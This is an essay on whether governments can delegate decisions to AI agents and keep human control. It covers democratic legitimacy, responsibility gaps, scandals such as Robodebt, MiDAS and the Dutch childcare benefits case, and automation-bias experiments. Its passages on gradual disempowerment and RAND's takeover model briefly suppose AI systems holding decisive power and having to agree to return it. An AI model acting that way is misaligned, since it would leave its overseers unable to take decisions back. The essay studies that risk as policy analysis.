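Accuracy alone doesn't give an AI agent the authority to decide. If a retired judge slipped into a courtroom and ruled on a case, the ruling would bind nobody, even if it were better than the sitting judge's. Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, hold that efficiency and accuracy are not enough for democratic legitimacy, and emphasise the public's access to the reasons for official decisions. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that a society is autonomous only if it authorises certain decisions itself. Human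 experts face similar limits under existing law. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* points out that administrative law sharply limits agencies even where they know more than Congress and the courts.

Philosophers haven't settled what makes automated decisions legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that writers often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with virtues such as fairness and accuracy, and that the leading theories, based on consent, public reason and democratic authorisation, fit automated systems badly. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque government is illegitimate only because opacity leads to breaches of duties owed to the public, and that automated decision-makers don't seem to have such duties. A natural reply is that the officials who deploy the system still have those duties.

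Surveys can't settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people appreciate the benefits of AI in public administration but feel they have lost control over democratic decisions, even when they read a favourable description of it. That is a good reason for governments to be careful, but it doesn't show that people have actually lost control, and a publicity campaign might remove the feeling without giving anybody more control.

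The argument from legitimacy holds however accurate AI agents become, but it requires less than its supporters sometimes suggest. An elected body must authorise the delegation, an identifiable person must answer for it, and there must be reasons that citizens can examine. A caseworker doesn't have to handle every file. These conditions are harder to meet in foreign policy, since citizens can't judge a delegation that their government keeps secret.

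### Officials who can refuse

Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy needs its officials to be moral agents, meaning people who can be responsible for what they do. Officials have something to gain and lose, so they accept rules they may dislike in exchange for a secure job and little blame for decisions made within those rules.

The same capacity lets officials resist bad instructions. Schmitz and Bryson call this "stewardship", which means protecting the state's long-term ability to act for the public good. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who observed that officials bring different moral outlooks to their work. One caseworker worries about fraud while a colleague looks for ways to help, and each corrects the other's excesses. Some officials will question a bad instruction or report it to a journalist.

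If the ruler who cuts benefits in a region that voted against him needs a hundred caseworkers to carry out the order, he has to worry that any of them might refuse. With an agent, he only has to worry about the few people who run it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the same point about police and armies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse orders.

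Critics can reply that conscience is unreliable. An official who is free to obstruct an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful one that voters wanted, or act on a prejudice. Schmitz and Bryson note that bureaucracies have taken part in atrocities. But resistance can work even if most officials aren't brave, because a single leaked memo can stop an abuse. The possibility of resistance is therefore a safeguard in the worst years, even though it does some harm in ordinary ones.

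Developers could try to build agents that refuse abusive orders, and this would help against a minor official who misuses the system. It is weaker protection against a government that controls the system, because whoever gives the abusive order can also order the refusal removed. Copies of one agent also tend to behave alike, so they are likely to all obey or all refuse. Greater accuracy in following instructions makes this worse, because it extends to bad instructions.

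Schmitz and Bryson don't conclude that governments should avoid AI. They compare it to the muscles and ligaments of an organisation, which add strength without choosing a direction, and they propose three requirements:

1. Every decision that involves AI must have clear and just lines of human accountability. The people held responsible need real discretion as well as something to lose.
2. People must be able to verify that the system works correctly. They needn't understand its internal workings. If it marks the disputed points in two documents, for example, a reader can compare the documents and see whether it found them.
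3. An agency should introduce AI only where it doesn't reduce either legitimacy or stewardship.

In the family's benefits case, the framework would require a named official with the power to change how the agent treats back pay and a way to check its results against real files. Before adopting the agent, the office would also have to ask whether enough experienced caseworkers would remain to notice and object if a minister misused it.

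The second requirement is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They hold that people can always evaluate a bureaucracy's AI as long as laws and decisions remain readable, but a readable refusal letter can still leave out the one fact that matters. Checking a list of diplomatic options is harder than comparing two documents the reader already has, because the reader must think of options that aren't on the list.

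The third requirement could rule out a lot, because standardising decisions tends to make an organisation less able to resist a bad order. Schmitz and Bryson expect few such conflicts in practice, because they think most agencies are inefficient enough to improve on one aim without harming the other. They concede that a new government with bad intentions could use the same transparent records against its own officials, and they suggest testing in advance how easily it could do so.

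### Responsibility gaps

Suppose an AI agent stops a family's benefits because of how it read a payslip, and they lose their home. People are normally to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen or controlled it. The caseworker never saw the file, the supplier never heard of the family, and the minister couldn't have predicted how the agent would read the payslip. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of responsibility gap in a 2004 paper on machines that learn.

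Schmitz and Bryson reply that such gaps result from design choices. Somebody decided to buy a system that keeps poor records, or to let it end benefits without naming a person to answer for the result. Schmitz and Bryson call a gap an "ethics sink" when people cover it up by treating the AI as the responsible party. An official who tells the family that "the system decided" is doing this.

Their reply is convincing about the duty to explain a harm, which a government can assign in advance, but less convincing about blame. A ministry might test its agent thoroughly and still cause a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This also happens without AI, when several officials each follow the rules and a family still loses its home.

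The argument gives only weak support for putting a person in the loop. A reviewer with no more real choice than Wagner's police officers had becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". She takes the blame for the system's failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The responsibility gap closes when responsibility rests with people who have real choices, often those who bought the system or set its limits.

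More accurate agents cause fewer harms, so there are fewer harms for which nobody is responsible. But responsibility for the remaining harms may be harder to assign, because overseers have less reason to expect a mistake from an agent that has been right for years.

### A right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that almost every machine decision already involves human judgement, because people choose an algorithm's goals and training data. A general right to a human decision would therefore add something only if it guaranteed a person's judgement after the machine has classified somebody, and he finds no justification strong enough for that guarantee.

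Accuracy doesn't justify having a person decide, because machines often make fewer mistakes on tasks that both can do. He argues that dignity may even be a reason to prefer the machine. Claimants in a busy welfare office have to reveal their problems to a powerful stranger who may judge them in minutes or dislike them, and some would rather deal with software.

Huq takes more seriously the idea that people need a chance to give their own reasons. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but warns against judging a system by one person's story. Reviewers who correct some mistakes can introduce others, and he cites research in which probation officers made risk predictions less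 accurate by overriding them.

Another possible justification is that the state should treat each person as an individual. Huq borrows an example from philosophy in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour. Huq thinks that statistical guesses are acceptable for predictions but less suitable for blaming someone for a past act. In a benefits office, this would make an agent more acceptable for choosing which files to check than for finding that a particular father committed fraud. However, an agent that reads the father's payslips has individual evidence, so the distinction doesn't always separate people from machines.

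Finally, Huq shares the concern that automation could upset the balance of power between governments and citizens, but he doubts that scattered individuals can correct the imbalance by claiming a right one at a time. He suggests "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one, with the decision coming from a system that has sound training data and meets accepted technical standards. Coglianese goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, predicting that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

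Huq's criticism is strong against a right that covers every decision, but weaker against the argument from legitimacy. In a footnote, he admits that he may have no complete answer to the claim that the state's moral authority depends on personal participation, because he offers no full theory of legitimacy. He also accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future. Solove and Matsumi (2023) give that exception more weight in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who want to replace flawed humans with machines overlook.

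The right he proposes instead would also be hard for a family to use. They would need data on thousands of other claimants to show that a system is badly calibrated, whereas they need only a payslip to show a caseworker that she has misread their income.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with much of Huq's criticism and concludes that the European right "has failed on all counts". But Adam-Prassl still wants the law to promote human agency, by involving people before, after and "above the loop" as well as in it. Shany (2023) finds that people who won recognition for new human rights in the past relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. By that standard, a right to a human decision could become established even if nobody derives it from first principles.

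Better agents weaken much of the case for this right. An agent can now ask a claimant to explain a sudden rise in income, read the answer and change its conclusion, which would have prevented a mistake like the one in the family's case. But an agent can't give the claimant a hearing before somebody who is accountable for ignoring them.

### Discretion and mercy

A mother misses the deadline to renew her benefit because her child is in hospital. The regulations excuse claimants who are ill but don't mention claimants with sick children. A sensible caseworker would probably see that the excuse ought to cover her. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials need discretion because no set of instructions can cover every case they meet.

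This argument is becoming a weaker reason to have human officials in particular decide. Schmitz and Bryson observe that more capable information processing could reduce the need for the kind of discretion Lipsky describes. An agent that understands the purpose of the excuse might treat the mother as well as the caseworker would, and do the same for every parent in her position.

Mercy is different because it spares people a consequence that the law does impose on them. Suppose the mother had no excuse and just forgot, and the penalty will cost her the flat. Huq regards the hope of mercy as a poor basis for a right, since nobody is entitled to mercy. He is correct, but a society can still want mercy to be possible in its public offices, and that requires officials who can depart from the rule.

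A ministry could instruct its agent to waive some penalties, but that would turn mercy into another rule with its own unforeseen cases. An official who waives a penalty also takes personal responsibility for the exception, which an agent can't do. But officials may show more mercy to people who resemble them or who tell their story well. The growth in sentencing differences after 2005 is a warning that discretion can be applied unevenly. An office can reduce the unfairness by recording its exceptions and comparing them.

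Although Coglianese is confident in automation, he worries that an automated state would lack empathy, and he wants people to still be able to speak to a human being. But if the person who listens can't change the result, their sympathy won't keep the mother from losing the flat.

Discretion also helps the law develop. Huq notes that the machine-learning tools he discusses need a fully specified goal, while human judgement leaves room for a law's meaning to change over time. He thinks other institutions could provide that flexibility. Courts could provide some of it, but only when people appeal, and the mother who forgot her deadline has no grounds to appeal.

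### Cumulative loss

The previous arguments each concern a particular decision or office, but Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when delegation spreads through a whole society. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, governments will have less reason to care what people want. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is.

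The nearest historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The comparison is useful, but oil states still need human police and administrators, so it can't show how a government would behave without human staff.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) have tried to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whatever everyone else prefers, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power when any member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of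 their members are human.

On a five-member appeal panel that decides by majority, replacing people with AI agents one at a time shifts control to the agents at the third replacement. Any three members who agree can decide an appeal. If agents take two seats, the three remaining people can still decide every appeal by themselves, and the agents can decide nothing without a human vote. If an agent takes a third seat, the three agents can decide every appeal when they agree, and the two remaining people can decide nothing without an agent's vote.

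Moon and Boudreaux describe two other ways to lose control. An office can reduce the number of people who decide, for example by cutting the panel to three members, so that two are enough for a majority. It can also let an agent choose which options reach the panel, as the diplomat's agent did. Counting seats would not reveal this, because all five members could still be human.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would fit that definition too, so a government would need to check who is in the coalition as well as its size. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems could be very costly. The last two also apply, on a smaller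 scale, to an office that has dismissed its experienced caseworkers.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles. A low override rate proves little by itself, as with the official who approves 400 recommendations a day.

Nobody has yet shown that this process is under way across a whole government. The RAND model can describe the loss of control but doesn't estimate its likelihood. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. Voters might notice the loss and reverse it long before it is complete. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may find this hard, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

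Greater accuracy makes each delegation easier to justify, so a cumulative loss of human agency becomes more likely. This argument supports limits on total delegation. It doesn't show that a caseworker should decide any particular claim, and one office that automates its simplest cases does little harm by itself. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields and regular checks on whether an organisation could take decisions back.

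Such limits will be especially hard to keep in foreign policy. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push states to use AI early and aggressively in diplomatic strategy as well as in weapons. A foreign ministry may fear that taking an extra week to consult its staff will give a rival an advantage, which a benefits office has no reason to fear.

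## How did people lose control over earlier automated decisions?

Governments have let software make or shape benefit decisions for decades. Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme, and the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits all ended in scandal. None of them used AI agents, and in the Dutch case officials still made the decisions. But inquiries, auditors and courts have examined all three closely enough to show who could have stopped the harm and why it went on for years.

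### How discretion moved to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described the underlying change before any of the three scandals became public. One of its examples is the Dutch student grants office, where officials used to decide for themselves who needed a grant. Some telephoned students to ask how they were doing. Officials could also be arbitrary, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

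The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To automate a step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

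The discretion that officials lost passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had to decide how the program would define the law's vague terms. In one case they built in a reading of the travel expenses rules that a court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every student's file, rather than only those handled by one caseworker.

Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this, since a program can't favour one applicant over another because of an official's mood. To address the new risks, they proposed that parliament check how agencies turn laws into software, that the public be able to inspect the decision rules, and that laws include hardship clauses for cases the rules don't fit. Three years later, the Netherlands introduced a benefits system without a general hardship clause.

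### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). For nearly two years it did so without active human oversight. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the $47 million system had a fault in importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. An employee reviewing a file might have noticed the missing information, but nobody had to review files when MiDAS decided alone. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, told Michigan Public (2016) that running a fully automated system this way had broken federal law.

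Michigan wrongly accused at least 20,000 people of unemployment fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, and some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from a state review of the computer's fraud findings, reported by the Associated Press (2017). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that 92% of the fraud findings that people appealed were not upheld. This is weaker evidence of the overall error rate, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal.

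A later review produced a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start to double-check the system's findings. The state's Supreme Court did not rule until 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. At the end of 2023 the agency was still planning to replace its old technology, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

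### Robodebt

People on Australian benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the whole year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services averaged the yearly income to look for overpayments. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her average over the year is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 every fortnight she claimed.

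Spreading income over time can be right, as it was for the father's back pay, but Robodebt did it without information about when people had earned their money. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation whose author wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people with irregular hours and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

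The officials who designed the scheme and presented it to ministers had the most influence. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services warned that averaging would require a change in the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned such a change might be needed. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the planned use of averaging, and the inquiry found it misleading, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Cabinet had the power to refuse the scheme but was not told the main reason to do so.

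From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people under the robodebt scheme, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

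A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Australia's Robodebt scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this finding the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government had already refunded money it had collected, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

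The official reports on the Dutch benefits scandal trace most of the damage to inflexible legislation, the benefits agency's reading of it, and the way officials treated parents. The tax authority also used a self-learning model that discriminated, and press accounts often blame the scandal on the algorithm. In a 2026 article in the Taipei Times, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh wrote that "a self-learning system" had wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also puts the algorithm at the centre of its account.

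*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, criticises parliament itself for passing such a rigid law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the agency to run like a machine and exceptions would slow it down.

Even so, the law did not require the agency's most damaging rule, known as "all or nothing". If a parent had forgotten a signature or not paid their full share of the childcare costs, the agency reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which the parent had already spent on childcare. In 2009 the government's lawyer had recommended a smaller reduction and an individual assessment, but said a case could be made for the strict reading of the law. The agency chose the strict reading without asking politicians,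 and the inquiry notes that it is unclear who made the decision.

Officials then made the rule's effects worse. From 2013 an anti-fraud team investigated childcare providers, and the agency stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used them before looking at individual families. Managers assumed that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% innocent, but they had no figures to support this.

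Officials also denied affordable repayment plans to parents they considered guilty of malice or gross negligence. These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if they didn't, the state could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. Officials labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people this way from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found the label unjustified by present-day criteria in 94% of cases, though that includes cases where officials had not recorded their reasons properly.

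The risk model selected applications for review, but staff decided what each applicant should get, according to the benefits agency's own study, Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new and changed applications for rent and childcare benefits, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model selected about 93,000 applications, 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff reduced or ended the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases.

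Officials labelled people malicious or grossly negligent in about 3,700 of the applications that the model had selected. Even if the model had caused all of those labels, it would account for at most about 15% of the people who received one. These figures don't fit the claim that an algorithm accused 35,000 families. That number looks like the upper estimate of how many people officials gave the label.

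Dienst Toeslagen also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. In the childcare sample, the state later recognised as victims of the scandal 146 of 500 people the model had selected and 145 of 500 people the agency had checked because their allowances were large. Two outside professors reviewed the study, but the comparison group for rent benefits turned out to be unsuitable, and nobody judged whether the original decisions were right. The agency's other checks were also harsh in those years, so similar treatment doesn't show that staff treated the people selected by the model fairly.

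The model helped choose who would face these checks, and it did so unfairly. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A later analysis found that another indicator also had a discriminatory effect, so the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry can't show how much this mattered, because risk profiles were outside its remit.

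Staff could reject the model's result, since they decided every selected case. But Amnesty International reports that they weren't told why an application had scored highly. They also didn't always use the safeguards they had. By law, the agency had to send a reminder before it stopped payments to someone who hadn't fully answered its questions, but only 71 of 221 such people in the model's childcare sample got one. The rate was even lower in the comparison group, at 14 of 197, so the model can't explain the missing reminders.

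The state has since paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each, but it may have paid many of them by mistake. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. They qualified because the agency had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond, but its records showed that many had received one. NRC's sources say that politicians feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again, so they kept the recovery staff from using those records.

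The ministry didn't explicitly deny this, but said it couldn't tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. Four months before NRC's report, government auditors had judged the letter records accurate and complete, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), sent to parliament in February. The ministry's letter adds that the records alone aren't enough to identify victims. If NRC's sources are right, the state used a second blanket rule to try to make up for the first, and again didn't look closely enough at individual cases.

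### Why correction took years

In each country, the person affected had to prove the government wrong, often with little chance of doing so. Robodebt checked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so someone who received a notice in 2016 might need payslips that were five years old. Michigan's state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. Dutch caseworkers on the group investigations thought parents were unlikely to have acted in good faith, so even the right documents might not convince them.

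Fewer staff were available to help after the Dutch government that took office in 2010 made major cuts to the tax authority's budget. A second parliamentary inquiry found that cuts and digitisation had reduced the help available to people who struggled with forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The benefits agency also received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, which gave managers a financial reason to look for parents' mistakes but little reason to look for their own.

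People could appeal, but winning an appeal rarely changed the rule. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each decision dealt with one person's debt, and the department kept using the method. The Dutch Council of State could have ended the "all or nothing" rule for everyone, but upheld it until October 2019. The agency treated these rulings as proof that it had no choice but to apply the rule. Law professor Marseille told the inquiry that the court would probably also have accepted a milder rule if the agency had adopted one. Another professor, Zijlstra, thought this less likely.

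Warnings reached people who could have acted on them. In late 2014, Dutch tax officials told Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, that "all or nothing" could cause parents serious financial problems. He supported a milder rule, but officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the policy, didn't want one, and he gave the matter no further thought. In 2017 a senior specialist at the benefits agency recommended compensating one group of parents, but its managers ignored the advice. The agency did not start reclaiming only part of the allowance until December 2019, ten years after it had chosen the strict rule. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it continued for another three years.

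### What the cases can show about AI agents

Robodebt used a fixed calculation, and the Dutch model produced only a risk score. An AI agent might have asked the Australian student when she earned her wages, and her answer would have cleared her. It would have helped a Dutch parent with a missing signature less, because the agency already knew the signature was missing and had decided that the parent should lose a year's allowance. An agent following that rule would have applied it too, possibly to more families.

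People also had formal control for most of this time. Dutch staff could reject the model's flags, ministers could propose changes to the law, and Australia's Cabinet could have refused Robodebt. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* reports that the second Dutch inquiry concluded all three branches of government had been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens. These cases are therefore poor evidence that adding a person to the process is enough to protect citizens.

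These cases are also poor evidence of how often automation fails, because they are well known only because they went so badly. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on Dutch agencies in which decisions followed the law much more closely when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of a case, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest.

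## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

The Dutch officials who relied too heavily on their software were probably showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A government that promises human review assumes its reviewers can overcome this tendency. Researchers have tested that assumption on recruiters, bankers, civil servants, military cadets, law students and doctors, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, people followed a biased machine up to nine times in ten, while in another they mostly ignored machine advice that would have earned them money.

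### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias takes two forms, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). A caseworker makes an error of commission if she ends a family's benefit on the agent's recommendation even though a payslip in the file shows that the family's extra income was back pay. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem in a file that she never opened because the agent raised no alert. Researchers mostly test for errors of commission because it is easy to show people bad advice and count how many follow it. Review by exception, in which staff check only the cases the agent flags, mostly exposes an office to errors of omission.

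The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it. Both can lead to fatal errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile units caused three deaths. The missiles' automated identification system failed, and the crews usually relied on its settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes made the reverse mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

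People can also follow a machine's advice selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) call this "selective adherence" in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. A caseworker might accept a fraud warning about an immigrant family but question the same warning about a family like her own. Her overall rate of agreement with the machine could still look reasonable.

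### Do people trust a machine more than an expert?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked Dutch citizens to act as members of a school board, a role ordinary citizens fill in the Netherlands. The board had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the lowest-scoring teacher had a good or mixed evaluation and one of the others had the bad one. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

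Participants were about as likely to dismiss the teacher with the low score when the score came from an algorithm as when it came from consultants, so there was no clear sign that people defer to machines in particular. In the first study, with 605 people, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the consultants. In the second, with 904, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. About four in five participants instead dismissed the teacher with the bad written evaluation.

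A third study put the same choice to 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who were even less willing to follow the algorithm. Only 4.8% followed it, compared with 8.6% who followed the consultants. But they answered in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants' caution may therefore have been a reaction to the scandal.

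These are the best-known experiments on automation bias in public administration, and they found none. However, they tested only whether people follow bad advice more often when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a consultant. A reviewer who follows both equally often would show no bias on this test but would still be no help to a claimant. The contrary evidence was also in the next column of a three-row table, whereas a caseworker may have to search a long file for it or telephone the family. The task also had no right answer. If the scores really were 95% accurate, many of the people who overrode them may have dismissed the wrong teacher.

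Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which used a task with right answers, also doesn't seem to show a general deference to machines. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and taught them to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each plane. In most rounds they then heard the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They changed it most often for a human analyst described as extensively tested and trained. When the adviser was described as still in training, they were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human.

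People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to beginners' overconfidence, since a little knowledge of AI can make people trust it before they have learned its limits. However, these percentages include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants also got only 2.65 of five practice planes right on average, barely better than a coin toss, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

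The experiment is more relevant to radar operators than to diplomats. A plane belongs to one side or the other, and the shape of its tail can show which. A diplomat has no comparable feature to check when an agent recommends a private warning to a neighbouring government.

### Good advice ignored, bad advice accepted

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to a wrong answer that the AI recommended, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser, whether human or machine, as for a less thoroughly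 tested one.

The paper suggests that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice planes correctly compared with 52% for the civilians. The gap in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and background in AI. However, background in AI had no measurable effect of its own in that analysis, which casts some doubt on the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

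The study also reports that both groups showed far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure is doubtful. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 1,560 rounds included AI advice. The paper calculates its percentages for civilians from 1,592 rounds, so they seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the participant. A person who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it hasn't rejected any advice. For the same reason, the rates of automation bias are probably too low.

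*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides firmer evidence that people ignore good advice. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers knew how well each choice would turn out. The professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third decided alone, and the others saw an AI system's grades for both applicants.

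Even when the AI most strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Lenders who saw the more accurate of two AI systems got back 109.8 points on average for each 100 they lent. They would have got back 119.8 if they had always followed the AI. Lenders without AI got back 109.1, no better than choosing at random. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

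The AI's advantage would probably shrink outside the experiment, because it had learned from the same group of applicants it later graded. The task also didn't suit the professionals, since years of interviewing job candidates don't help much in guessing how fast a stranger can add. In follow-up interviews, participants doubted that an AI could rate something as personal as an interview. Still, they did no better than chance on their own and turned down help that would have improved their results.

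### Advice that fits a stereotype

Although the professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice, its bias still affected their choices. The Joint Research Centre built two versions of the system. The "fair" version had no data on applicants' gender or nationality, while the "generic" version used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which version they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two versions equally often and afterwards rated them as equally fair.

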